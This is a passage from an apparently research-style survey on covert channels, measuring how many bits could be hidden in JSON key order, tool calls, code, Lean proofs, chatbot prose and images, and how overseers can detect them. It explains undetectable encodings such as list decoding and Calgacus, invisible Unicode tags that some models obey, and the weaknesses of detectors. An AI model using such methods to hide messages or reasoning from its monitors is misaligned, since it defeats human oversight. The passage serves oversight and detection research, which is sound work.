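The order of n keys can hide log₂(n!) bits, which is 61.1 bits for twenty keys. *Protocol-independent Detection of "Messaging Ordering" Network Covert Channels* (2021) gives the same formula for messages hidden in the order of n network packets.

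Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PEMark*, hide a watermark in the order of a record's keys to help a company trace leaked data. Their software, which sits between a server and its users, numbers the possible key orders and sends each record in the order whose number equals the payload. A 64-bit payload needs 21 keys, because 20! is smaller than 2⁶⁴ and 21! is larger. They give 34 keys for 128 bits, but 34! is slightly less than 2¹²⁸, so the correct number is 35. They tried the method on replies from DeepSeek, OpenAI and GitHub. The data remained fully usable, and each request took about 20 milliseconds longer.

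Reordering a record's keys can hide information and leave the record usable, but the new order can still look suspicious. Software that generates records usually writes the keys in the same order every time, so anyone who has seen an earlier record can spot a change. A fixed order has no entropy, so no information can be hidden in it undetectably.

Suppose a less regular system uses its usual order 99 times in 100 and otherwise picks any other order at random. Whether the order is the usual one has 0.08 bits of entropy, and the rare free choice adds 0.01 × 21.8 = 0.22 bits, for a total of 0.30 bits per record. A sender who used all 3.6 million orders equally often would use the full raw capacity of 21.8 bits per record. But an observer who flagged every unusual order would miss only one such message in 3.6 million, though they would also flag 1% of innocent records.

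An overseer can set an upper bound on this entropy from ordinary logs. If 1,000 independent records all have the same key order, then with 95% confidence the system uses other orders at most about 0.3% of the time. Even if it chose uniformly among all the other orders in those cases, the entropy would be under 0.1 bits per record. If the overseer can alter the records, it is simpler to sort the keys.

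### Other choices in records and tool calls

JSON parsers ignore spaces and line breaks between fields, and they usually read 2.5 and 2.50 as the same number. In principle, spacing can hide an unlimited amount of information, because a record can contain any number of spaces. But standard programs space records predictably, so the entropy of the spacing is normally close to zero.

Numeric fields can hide data in digits beyond the precision of the measurement. If a system reports temperatures to seven decimal places from a sensor that is accurate to two, the last five digits are noise. Each random digit has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of entropy, so every reading can hide about 16.6 bits. An observer can tell that the digits were changed by comparing the report with the sensor's own log, but not from the report alone. Free-text fields, such as "notes" or "reason", can hide as much as the same prose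 outside a structured format.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software, produce a lot of structured data as tool calls. A tool call is a request such as "search for this phrase" or "read this file", with arguments in named fields. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* lists these arguments among the carriers of hidden data, partly because an agent sends them many times in a session. It also warns that data can be hidden in properties other than the content, such as the number, size, order and timing of the messages.

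*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes an attack that uses some of these properties. A web page controlled by the attacker offers an agent several items to request. The attacker can infer which of four subtasks the agent is pursuing, which is 2 bits of information, from which item it requests, how many requests it makes or their order. The agent leaks this information unintentionally, but a system could use the same variation to send information deliberately. Strict rules for the arguments of each call would leave this channel open.

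No one seems to have measured how many bits a current agent could hide in ordinary tool calls. To do so, a developer could run the same task many times, log the calls, and estimate the entropy of each call given the task and the earlier results. Even a small figure would matter because agents can make many calls. At a tenth of a bit per call, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day could hide 100 bits a day.

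### Where programs vary

Programs allow more choices than records do. The writer chooses the names, comments and layout. Independent statements can come in any order, many expressions have equivalents, and a completely different algorithm would often do the same job.

A short function might have four variables with eight sensible names each, three opening statements that can go in any order, and two later expressions that the author could each write in two ways. The names have a raw capacity of 4 × 3 = 12 bits, the order log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits and the expressions 2 bits, for a total of 16.6 bits, not counting comments. Programmers' habits reduce this a good deal. If the system names a loop counter "i" 95% of the time and otherwise picks equally among the other seven names, the entropy of that name is 0.43 bits instead of 3. Later uses of a name add no capacity because they have to match the first.

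Models also tend to favour certain methods. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had models write programs for graphics chips, for inputs of ten sizes. These programs have settings that control how the chip divides the work. Many values produce a correct program, and the fastest ones depend on the input size. Yet for matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the programs, and the models kept reusing a few values at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8. A sender who spread its choices over all the workable values would stand out, although every program would still run correctly.

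Long stretches of forced text separate these choices. *EARL* (2025) studied models writing the code that specifies a chip's circuits. Entropy was close to zero at closing keywords and numbers and higher at words such as "if", where the design could change. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning.

### The entropy of code and prose

In 2012 Abram Hindle and colleagues found that Java was much easier to predict than English, even for simple models that use only the few preceding tokens. Recent work allows the same comparison for text written by language models, which is the relevant comparison for hidden messages.

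*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the average entropy per token when the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B continued news articles from the C4 collection, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short Python programs from the MBPP+ collection. Entropy was lower for the programs and the mathematics than for the news. The values appear only in a chart, but the same model did all three tasks, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure.

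*Prior Knowledge or Search?* reports the average entropy per token of code written by two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote code for seven standard operations in six languages for graphics chips. For both models, the average was among the lowest for CUDA, a very common language, and highest for TVM IR, a much rarer one. The test description doesn't give the sampling temperature or the base of the logarithm, so the table below shows a range that covers both usual bases.

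As a reference point for prose, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models continue Wikipedia articles at temperature 1. With Qwen2.5-14B, three random excerpts from the middle of the entropy range read well and averaged 3.6 to 3.7 bits per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports almost the same value, 3.7 bits, for a slightly different quantity, a model's average surprisal per token on human-written text.

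| Text | Model | Temperature | Entropy in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA code | gpt-oss-120b | not given | 0.06–0.08 |
| TVM IR code | gpt-oss-120b | not given | 0.10–0.14 |
| CUDA code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | not given | 0.10–0.15 |
| TVM IR code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | not given | 0.16–0.23 |
| Encyclopaedia prose, middle of the range | Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 3.6–3.7 |

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* describes an encoding program that uses nearly 100% of the available entropy. At the rates in the table, such a program could hide 64 bits in about 18 tokens of prose. It would need about 280 tokens of Qwen3-Coder-Next's TVM IR code, or up to 1,100 tokens of gpt-oss-120b's CUDA code, to hide the same amount.

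These figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect of the format. Qwen2.5-14B was a base model, trained only to continue text, whereas the two code-writing models had been trained further to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that such training lowers entropy in every model family they tested except Llama 3, where they suspect a technical fault. A lower temperature also reduces entropy. A fair comparison would have one current model write both code and prose at the same temperature, but published figures like these are hard to find for the largest models.

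Prose can be as predictable as code. One of Cao and colleagues' low-entropy excerpts, a passage about an episode of the television series *The Office*, has about 0.1 bits of entropy per token. They describe their low-entropy texts as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data.

Model size seems to affect the room for hidden data more in code than in prose. Cao and colleagues compared each base model's entropy with its average surprise at human text, and found that the entropy was higher and rose as the output got longer. Making the model ten times larger roughly halves the excess for code, but reduces it by only about a tenth for prose. If the trend continues, larger base models will have less room to hide data in code, but nearly as much in prose.

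Stricter formats may not always leave less room to hide information. TVM IR has tighter rules than CUDA, but the models' entropy was higher in TVM IR for all seven operations. For matrix multiplication by Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was more than three times as high (0.206 against 0.064). The researchers think the models are less familiar with TVM IR. If so, an overseer who moved a system from a common language to an obscure one with tighter rules might increase how much information the system could hide without detection.

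Most of the variety in code may lie in its names. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measured how well simple predictors, which see only a few preceding tokens, could predict the next token in Python programs. Code from the most regular of three language models averaged 4.31 bits per token as written and 0.75 bits after the researchers replaced its names with standard ones. After the same replacement, code from each of the other two models averaged 0.82 bits, and code from human programmers averaged 0.95. These numbers are much higher than those in the table because the predictors have no information about the program's purpose and can't use earlier occurrences of a name that are too far back.

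### Three ways to misjudge the entropy

Park and colleagues ran their model at temperature zero, so it chose the most probable token at every step. They measured the entropy of its token probabilities, but its output had almost no entropy because the model would write the same program each time. An overseer who can run the same model on the same prompt could therefore detect a payload by comparing the two programs, although small arithmetic differences between machines could also make them differ.

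Measuring entropy along only the most probable path can also miss choices that a different first token would have opened up. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that tightly constrained outputs can offer a useful choice between whole sequences that token-by-token watermarks fail to exploit. Averaging token entropies over many outputs sampled at the actual temperature includes these choices, because the entropy of a whole output equals the sum of the average entropies of its tokens.

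An average over tokens can also be too high. A model may be able to write an indent of eight spaces as one token or as two tokens of four spaces, and the reader sees eight spaces either way. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) therefore sets the ceiling for perfectly hidden bits at the entropy of the visible text, which excludes choices between tokens that produce the same text.

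Model-written code is much easier to detect when the observer knows what task it was written for. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish model-written programs from human ones by their token entropy. They measured how often each method correctly ranked a random pair of programs, one of each kind, so guessing scores 50%. On the MBPP collection, entropy alone scored 56% on average over seven models. They then had a detector model guess each program's task and computed the entropy given that task. The score rose to 92% with one guess and 94% with four.

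The reasoning of Ashkenazi and colleagues also applies to hidden messages, though they were not looking for them. Someone who knows the task can compare a program with other solutions to the same problem, rather than having to allow for every program anyone might write. An overseer has usually seen the prompt, so the relevant figure is the entropy of code given the task.

### Data hidden in source code and compiled programs

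Early methods hid data in features of code that a computer ignores. *Hiding Inside HTML and Other Source Codes* (2010) used letter case in languages that don't distinguish capital letters from small ones. A five-letter command there has a raw capacity of five bits, one for the case of each letter. But hardly anyone mixes cases within a command, so a glance at the source code would reveal the payload.

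Compiling a program usually removes comments and layout, and often variable names. Hydan, a tool that Rakan El-Khalil and Angelos Keromytis presented in 2004, hid data in the remaining machine instructions by replacing some with equivalent ones, such as an addition of 5 with a subtraction of −5. It could hide about one bit for every 110 bits of program, or roughly 9 kilobytes in a one-megabyte program. But compilers use some equivalent instructions much more often than others. In 2009 Jorge Blasco and colleagues published a test, based on how often each instruction appeared, that made no errors in separating files with Hydan messages from clean files in their sample.

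Later methods tried to make the changes look natural. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (2023) trained neural networks to embed bits in variable names and in rearrangements of the code that don't change what it does. In early trials with names alone, accuracy and capacity were often poor. Even if names account for most of the variety in code, each name has to suit its context and decode to the right bits in the receiver's network, which rules out many of the names a programmer might use.

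Park and colleagues hid 16-bit payloads, written as eight digits from 0 to 3, in Python programs of at most 600 tokens. At each step, their method sorts the vocabulary by probability and deals it into four groups. It then picks the group that stands for one of the payload's digits and multiplies the odds of that group's tokens by about 12. A token that was a hundred times as likely as any other is still the most likely choice, so steps where one token is nearly certain cannot carry a digit. To compensate, the method repeats each digit up to 75 times.

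Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) report in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that when Llama and Mistral models do routine tasks, the most probable token has a probability of at least 50% at more than 90% of steps. They describe coding as nearly deterministic.

When Park and colleagues' method hid a 16-bit payload, 26.2% of the programs passed all their tests. The pass rate was 36.8% for a version that adds only a yes-or-no mark with a weaker push, and 20.6% for an earlier 16-bit method. A detector with the key ranked marked programs above human-written ones 98.3% of the time for Park and colleagues' method and 48.4% of the time for the earlier one, which is no better than guessing.

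These detection rates are for someone who has the key. There are fewer results for observers without it, and those matter more for oversight. Park and colleagues' method changes the model's probabilities, so it isn't perfectly secure, and the extra failures would be a warning sign to an overseer who runs the programs. A method that preserves the probabilities would avoid both problems, but it could hide no more bits than the code's entropy.

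### A yes/no field, a commented program and a checked proof

A field that accepts only "yes" or "no" has a raw capacity of one bit. If the overseer knows the right answer, the undetectable capacity is zero, because encoding a payload would sometimes require a wrong answer. The system can hide bits only where it could reasonably answer either way. Suppose a model screens loan applications, and is certain about 95% of them and evenly split on the rest. Its answers then have an average entropy of 0.05 bits each, so 10,000 answers have room for 500 bits, provided the receiver can tell which applications were borderline.

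A long program with free comments lies near the other extreme. At the rates in the table, 2,000 tokens of code have between 116 and 462 bits of entropy. Another 500 tokens of comments, with only one bit of entropy per token, would add 500 bits. The comments could therefore hold more than half of the undetectable capacity while making up a fifth of the text. The total may be a little lower than this sum, because a comment that describes the next few lines makes them easier to predict. Ashkenazi and colleagues treat comments as part of the task description for this reason.

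A machine-checked proof can hide a great deal or almost nothing, depending on who sees it. Proof checkers such as Lean verify a mathematical argument step by step. The author writes the proof using tactics (commands that simplify or split up what remains to be proved) and lemmas (smaller results proved along the way). Most theorems have many valid proofs. One author might use a single powerful tactic where another writes twenty small steps, and ten lemmas that don't depend on each other can be arranged in 3.6 million orders. The raw capacity can therefore be very large if the recipient reads the proof itself.

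If the overseer chooses the statement, runs the checker, deletes the proof and tells the reader only whether it passed, the reader can learn at most one bit. The system's choices of lemmas, tactics and names are deleted with the proof. If the system normally succeeds 99% of the time, the result has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the system would have to fail more often than usual to convey more.

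This works only if the overseer controls everything else the reader sees. If the system could choose which of 1,000 statements to prove, that choice alone would have a raw capacity of almost 10 bits. The time the system takes to answer could also carry information, unless the overseer releases results on a fixed schedule. The checker also has to verify the overseer's exact statement, using the overseer's definitions, because otherwise a proof might pass without proving what the overseer asked for.

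Deleting a proof's text loses little when people only need to know that the statement is true. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so later proofs that rely on the result cannot depend on how it was proved. Programs are different because somebody has to run them. A user can discard a machine-checked proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but has to keep the program, along with any information its author hid in the choice of algorithm.

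Mathematicians often want to read a proof for its ideas, and then the entropy of the text matters again. Published measurements of this entropy, or of hidden payloads in machine-checked proofs, are hard to find, and the figures for code are a poor substitute. A model that is unsure which tactic to use may be choosing mostly among tactics that the checker would reject. The entropy should therefore be measured over proofs that pass, which would require collecting many accepted proofs of the same statement from the same model.

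## Prose

A written answer can carry hidden data in its characters, its wording and its meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a city to visit, and it replies "Try Lisbon, which is cheap and sunny." An invisible character after "Lisbon" would be a choice of characters, "inexpensive" in place of "cheap" a choice of wording, and Prague in place of Lisbon a choice of meaning. The entropy of the whole reply is the sum

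H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning) + H(characters | wording).

The three terms differ a lot in size, and an overseer needs a different check for each.

### Characters, wording and meaning

Invisible characters have no upper limit on raw capacity, because a sender can insert as many as it likes. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, so each character chosen freely from that set can carry 7 bits. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) compares two codes. One uses eight zero-width characters for each hidden character. The other needs only one of Unicode's "tags", an obsolete set with an invisible counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character. The 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" therefore need 96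 zero-width characters or 12 tags. The receiver may be another AI system. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading language models read tags as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

Filters reduce this capacity sharply. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports that only two invisible characters were still usable after filtering by various platforms, which leaves one bit per inserted character. The byte-reading filter described earlier reduces the capacity further. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) used zero-width characters to hide eight bits in each of 160 chatbot replies, and a simple scanner separated these from the 160 clean originals without error. If an overseer runs such a scanner, invisible characters can carry almost no information undetected.

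Information hidden in word choice is harder to police because every word in the message is ordinary. As in code, the amount that can be hidden depends on how many alternatives are acceptable and how evenly the writer normally uses them. An observer can check for hidden information by comparing the words with the writer's usual habits or, for a language model, with the model's probabilities.

How much information an AI system can hide in the meaning of an answer depends on how many different answers would suit the question. A chatbot that recommends three cities in order from a list of twenty has 6,840 possible answers, a raw capacity of 12.7 bits. If it gives the same three cities in the same order 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, the entropy is only 3.3 bits. Checking that each recommendation is sensible won't reveal a hidden message, since all of them are sensible.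 The overseer would have to ask the same question many times and count how often each city comes up. Few bits can be hidden in the meaning, but they survive a faithful paraphrase.

### From synonyms to sampling

Early methods edited an existing text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 hiding methods and 60 detectors, and traces the development of word substitution. In 2005 Igor Bolshakov checked that a synonym formed natural phrases with the words around it. Ching-Yun Chang and Stephen Clark later tested synonyms against counts of short word sequences. More recent versions use a language model such as BERT to suggest replacements for a blanked-out word. Some methods also preserve how often each synonym appears overall, so that a simple frequency count would not reveal the substitutions.

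Word-substitution methods all have a low capacity, because most words in a text have no good substitute. Dimgba and Williams tried to hide up to eight bits per reply by swapping synonyms in replies of about 64 or 256 tokens. In 52 of the 160 replies they found no usable word, partly because each substitute had to leave the number of tokens unchanged. The other replies carried between one and four bits.

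A sender who generates the text from scratch can hide data in every word. Tina Fang and colleagues did this with a small neural network in 2017, and within two years other groups had matched the hidden bits to the network's probabilities. One group used variable-length codes like those in the four-token table earlier. Zachary Ziegler and colleagues used arithmetic coding, which treats the payload as a number between 0 and 1. Each possible next token gets a stretch of that range whose length equals its probability, and the sender writes the token whose stretch contains the number.

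Meteor, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, added a cryptographic proof of security. It encrypts the payload again at every token, and the receiver learns only the leading bits that all numbers in the token's stretch share. In the earlier two-token example, the model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. In binary, some numbers from 0 to 0.6 begin with 0 and others with 1, so the receiver learns nothing from A. The numbers from 0.6 to 1 all begin with 1, so the receiver learns one bit from B. The average is 0.4 bits per token, although the entropy is 0.97, because Meteor discards the rest when it encrypts again for the next token.

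Two methods from 2023 preserve the model's distribution exactly, whereas Yan and colleagues class Meteor as only approximate. The first, minimum entropy coupling (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues), is slow. The second, Discop (Ding and colleagues), is faster but wastes more capacity. Most work since has tried to achieve both speed and capacity.

### List decoding

In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, published in April 2026, Kaiyi Pang and Minhao Bai describe a method that comes very close to the entropy ceiling. It lets the receiver stay unsure of the payload bits for longer than earlier methods, which mostly tried to settle some of them at each token.

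Sender and receiver start with the same list of about a million possible messages. At each step, they use their shared key to draw one token from the model's distribution for every message on the list. The sender writes the token drawn for the real message, and the receiver crosses out every message with a different token. In the 60/40 example, writing A leaves about 60% of the list and conveys log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits, while writing B leaves about 40% and conveys 1.32 bits. The average is 0.97 bits, the full entropy. When the list gets short, both sides replace each remaining message with two longer ones, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Twenty check bits at the end identify the right message. No feasible test can distinguish the text from ordinary output, because each written token is an ordinary draw from the model.

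Pang and Bai tested this on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The models answered everyday instructions in up to 800 tokens. The table gives the hidden bits per token and, in brackets, the share of the text's information that each method used.

| Method | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.60 (63%) | 0.96 (59%) | 0.36 (54%) |
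| Meteor, reordered | 0.67 (64%) | 0.96 (60%) | 0.37 (54%) |
| Discop | 0.41 (40%) | 0.74 (44%) | 0.34 (48%) |
| Discop, reordered | 0.74 (80%) | 1.23 (85%) | 0.51 (77%) |
| Group | 0.65 (59%) | 1.09 (62%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| Shimmer | 0.64 (78%) | 1.15 (84%) | 0.57 (72%) |
| SparSamp | 0.81 (87%) | 1.36 (91%) | 0.63 (93%) |
| List decoding | 0.79 (98%) | 1.60 (99%) | 0.67 (99%) |

The share of entropy used is a fairer comparison than the number of bits hidden, because each method generated its own texts and some happened to have more entropy than others. For Llama 3, the entropy ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 bits per token. Such differences probably also explain why, with Mistral, SparSamp hid slightly more bits than list decoding while using a smaller share of the entropy.

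At these rates, an 800-token reply can hide about 540 bits with Llama 3, enough for 67 letters at the usual eight bits each, and about 1,280 bits with Qwen2, enough for 160. List decoding took about as long per token as ordinary sampling, and the receiver made no errors in 1,000 texts.

Practical systems may fall short of this because the receiver has to recover the exact tokens from the visible text. According to Yan and colleagues, no existing fix for mismatched tokens combines provable security with high capacity. One such fix, SyncPool, is provably secure, but its capacity drops to zero over a full vocabulary, the setting Pang and Bai used in their experiments.

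### Why newer chat models leave less room

List decoding already uses 98% or 99% of the available information, so better encoding can add almost nothing. The remaining limit is the model's entropy, which Cao and colleagues found usually falls when developers train a base model to follow instructions. Training for helpful answers in a consistent style moves probability from many possible continuations to a few preferred ones.

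*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of choices for the next token, which it calls the "branching factor". This equals 2^H, where H is the average entropy in bits per token. Chat training typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token. In the opening words of an answer, the training can reduce it from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26. A base model's entropy also drops quickly if someone starts its answer with a few chatbot-style words, so the tendency is partly present before chat training.

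Whole answers also become more alike after chat training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 questions to the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each at temperature 1, and grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The ten answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the chat model. The entropy over groups fell from about 3.1 bits per question to 1.2, assuming the published values use natural logarithms. The base model's figure is probably too low, since ten samples can give at most 3.3 bits. These numbers roughly indicate how many bits the choice of answer could hide, but they are likely to overstate it, because answers with the same meaning but different wording can fall into different groups.

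A model's release date alone doesn't reliably predict its entropy. Qwen2 and Llama 3 both came out in 2024, but Qwen2's entropy was two and a half times as high in Pang and Bai's test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, found a similar gap between Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All four hiding methods they tried had a smaller payload with the Llama model, which the researchers attributed to its lower entropy. Experiments like these use small open models, so the figures may not apply to the largest chatbots.

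Sharper distributions also make senders who ignore them easier to detect. In the 60/40 example, using both tokens equally often gives an observer only 0.029 bits of evidence per token. With a 95/5 split, it gives 0.71 bits, about 25 times as much. A longer answer can make up for low entropy, but Llama 3 would have to write roughly five times as many tokens to hide as much as base-model prose at 3.6 bits per token.

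### Hiding a text in another text of the same length

Calgacus, the method in Norelli and Bronstein's *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), seems at first to exceed these limits. It can turn a political attack on Julius Caesar into a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. Anyone with the same model and the secret prompt can recover the attack word for word. An open model with 8 billion parameters is enough, and a laptop can encode or decode a paragraph in seconds.

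At each point in the secret text, Calgacus has the model rank its vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token, and records the rank of the actual next token. It then writes the recipe by starting from a prompt for a recipe and choosing the token with the same rank at each step. Most words in a sensible text are near the top of the model's ranking, so most words in the recipe are too.

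Calgacus can hide a message in text of the same length without exceeding the entropy limit because it relies on the message being predictable, and a predictable message contains few bits per token. When Norelli and Bronstein hid 32 random-looking characters, equivalent to 128 bits, the model produced the incoherent text "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages years long lost into places". List decoding could hide the same 128 bits in about 190 tokens of normal Llama 3 output.

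To test whether the fake texts were plausible, the researchers computed the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to each of 1,000 Reddit posts, cut to 85 tokens. They then hid three of these posts, one of average probability and two near the extremes, in 100 fake texts each. The probabilities of all the fakes fell within the range for real posts, while those of random words and random characters did not.

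An observer could still detect the fakes statistically. Reddit posts vary enormously in probability, so a fake can easily fall within their range. The fakes were also less probable on average than the posts they concealed, and an observer could exploit the cause. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but Calgacus writes "Caesar" only if the next rank from the secret text is 1. In a magazine article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, only about 40% of tokens had that rank.

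Suppose a text contains ten places where the next word is 95% certain, and an observer flags any text that misses the obvious word at least three times. If the misses are independent, this test flags about 1.2% of ordinary model outputs and 98.8% of the fakes. The observer doesn't need the secret prompt, because the nearby words make "Caesar" obvious. A casual reader may notice only clumsy writing.

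Norelli and Bronstein avoid a formal security model because it would require exact probabilities for all plausible human text, which nobody has. The lack of these probabilities matters less to a chatbot's overseer, who can use the chatbot's own distribution, from which Calgacus's output departs. Norelli and Bronstein also show that the sender can plausibly deny the message. Some wrong prompts decode the fake text into a harmless one that is about as probable as the real secret, so a sender under pressure can hand over one of those prompts.

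In the most worrying example, a company publicly offers a well-behaved chatbot. The company could encode answers from an unfiltered model in the chatbot's polite refusals, and users could decode the hidden answers at home with an ordinary open model. Anyone who checked only the visible text would find nothing wrong.

Fluency can also mislead in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues describe a known conflict between text that looks natural to people and text that matches the statistics of normal writing. A method that always picks very likely words produces smooth prose, but with fewer unlikely words than normal writing has.

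### Detecting hidden messages in generated text

Most detectors of hidden messages in text are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Of the 60 that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 used a collection of tweets and 43 used film reviews. Researchers typically use the original human sentences as the innocent texts, and create the texts with hidden messages by having a model continue the opening words of those sentences. A classifier can do well on such data just by telling human writing from machine writing. For AI oversight, the useful test is whether it can tell a model's outputs with hidden messages from the same model's ordinary outputs.

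Dimgba and Williams ran that kind of test on replies from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their detector combined 17 measurements, such as the average probability of the words according to two other, smaller models. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. They trained the detector on nine topics and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten topics. The table shows how often the detector ranked a reply with a payload above a clean one, and how many messages it caught with a threshold that flagged one of the 104 clean replies.

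| Hiding place | Payload | Correct ranking | Messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice | about 1 bit per token | 98.6% | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 bits per reply | 72.5% | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 8 bits per reply | 100% | 104 of 104 |

The wording method with the larger payload was much easier to detect, though the two wording methods also differ in other ways. With a looser threshold, the detector caught most of the synonym messages but flagged a third of the clean replies. The results combine replies of about 64 and 256 tokens, so they don't show whether longer texts are easier to classify, as theory predicts.

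Even the 98.6% result would be of limited use where hidden messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million replies have a message hidden in their token choices. At the strict threshold, the detector would flag about 490 of them, along with about 9,600 replies that have no hidden message, so only about one in twenty flagged replies would contain one.

The strong results also apply only to methods that distort the model's output distribution, because Dimgba and Williams tested no method that preserves it. The token-choice method splits the eight most likely tokens into two groups and writes one from the group that stands for the next payload bit. It therefore skips the most likely token about half the time, even when that token is almost certain. Synonym swaps and invisible characters change the text after the model has written it. List decoding preserves the distribution, since it neither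 skews the choice of tokens nor edits the finished text.

Pang and Bai tested such methods with a detector built on BERT. They trained and tested it on 1,000 texts with hidden messages and 1,000 without. For list decoding, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed messages and false alarms, was between 50% and 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The security proof already implies this result, and the experiment adds little further evidence of security, because similar detectors also fail on a method with no such proof.

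Jiang and colleagues' method hides three bits at a time by choosing evenly among the eight most likely tokens, wherever the entropy among those eight is at least 1.8 bits. An even choice among eight has 3 bits of entropy, so each such token can provide up to 1.2 bits of evidence of a hidden message to an observer who has the model. Over a whole reply, that should be plenty to detect it. Yet three BERT-based detectors, each developed on 2,000 texts and trained on the words alone, without the model's probabilities, were right only 49% to 57% of the time. A near-chance score from a detector of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't proved theirs secure.

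Jiang and colleagues' method had about three times the payload of Meteor and Discop, but some of that advantage must come from shorter secret messages. Jiang and colleagues compressed theirs with a language model, while the older methods received messages in a standard code.

Detectors are also weaker on unfamiliar text. Dimgba and Williams' detector worked on new topics, but the same two models had written all the replies. Research on telling AI text from human text gives some idea of what could happen with new models. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on an unseen type of text from an unseen model. Their average F1 score ranged from 43% on one collection, which is no better than guessing, to 81% on another. Hidden messages are likely to be harder to detect, since the same model writes the text with and without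 them.

An overseer who runs the model can generate the reply again and compare the two, as with programs written at temperature zero. This is a much stronger check than any classifier, and it also works for sampled text if the overseer supplies and records the random numbers. A payload that replaced those numbers should cause a mismatch, even if the wording had exactly the right distribution. An outside observer can't do this and has to look for mistakes in how the message was hidden. Yan and colleagues point out that in experiments the text often stops as soon as the last hidden bit is in place, so the reply breaks off in the middle of a thought.

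## Images and audio

A picture or a recording contains far more data than a page of text. A 256 × 256 colour picture has three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, or 1,572,864 bits. CD-quality stereo has 44,100 samples per second on each of two channels and 16 bits per sample, or about 1.41 million bits per second. The text of an 800-token chatbot reply fits in about 30,000 bits. If nobody checked, a sender could fill all of this space with a hidden message, but the picture would look like television static and the recording would sound like a hiss.

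Ordinary image and audio files vary much less than their size would allow. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so an observer can guess most of a pixel's bits from the pixels around it. The rest is mainly noise from the camera sensor, which affects the lowest bits. An MP3 file at 128 kilobits per second sounds much like a CD to most listeners, although it has only an eleventh of the data. A sender can hide a payload in the data that listeners don't miss, but this works only if nobody compresses the file or runs a statistical test on it.

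### Small changes to pixels, coefficients and samples

The simplest method overwrites the lowest bit of each value. A grey pixel with a brightness of 142, on a scale from 0 to 255, stays at 142 if the payload bit is 0 and becomes 143 if it is 1. Nobody can see the difference. This gives a raw capacity of 196,608 bits in a 256 × 256 colour picture and 88,200 bits in a second of CD stereo.

The method leaves an obvious statistical trace, because it can change 142 only to 143 and 143 only to 142. If 600 pixels had the value 142 and 400 had 143, about 500 pixels have each value afterwards. An observer who finds the same evening out in many pairs of values can be almost certain that somebody has overwritten the lowest bits. The sender can avoid this trace by randomly adding or subtracting 1 whenever a pixel's lowest bit is wrong, but that still adds noise to areas that are normally smooth.

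Most photographs online are JPEG files. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block with 64 coefficients, one for the average brightness and 63 for increasingly fine patterns. It then rounds the coefficients, and many of those for fine patterns become zero. This rounding would scramble a payload hidden in the pixels, so the sender changes the rounded coefficients instead, usually by 1. Researchers measure these payloads in bits per non-zero coefficient, excluding the coefficients for average brightness.

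Modern methods are adaptive, meaning they choose where to make changes. They score every pixel by how easily a change there could be detected, with high scores in a clear sky and low scores in gravel or leaves. They then look for the set of changes that encodes the payload with the lowest total score. Good codes also reduce the number of changes. To hide 0.4 bits per pixel, simple overwriting changes 20% of the pixels, while an ideal code that can add or subtract 1 needs to change only about 6%. An adaptive method makes more changes than this to keep them in low-scoring areas.

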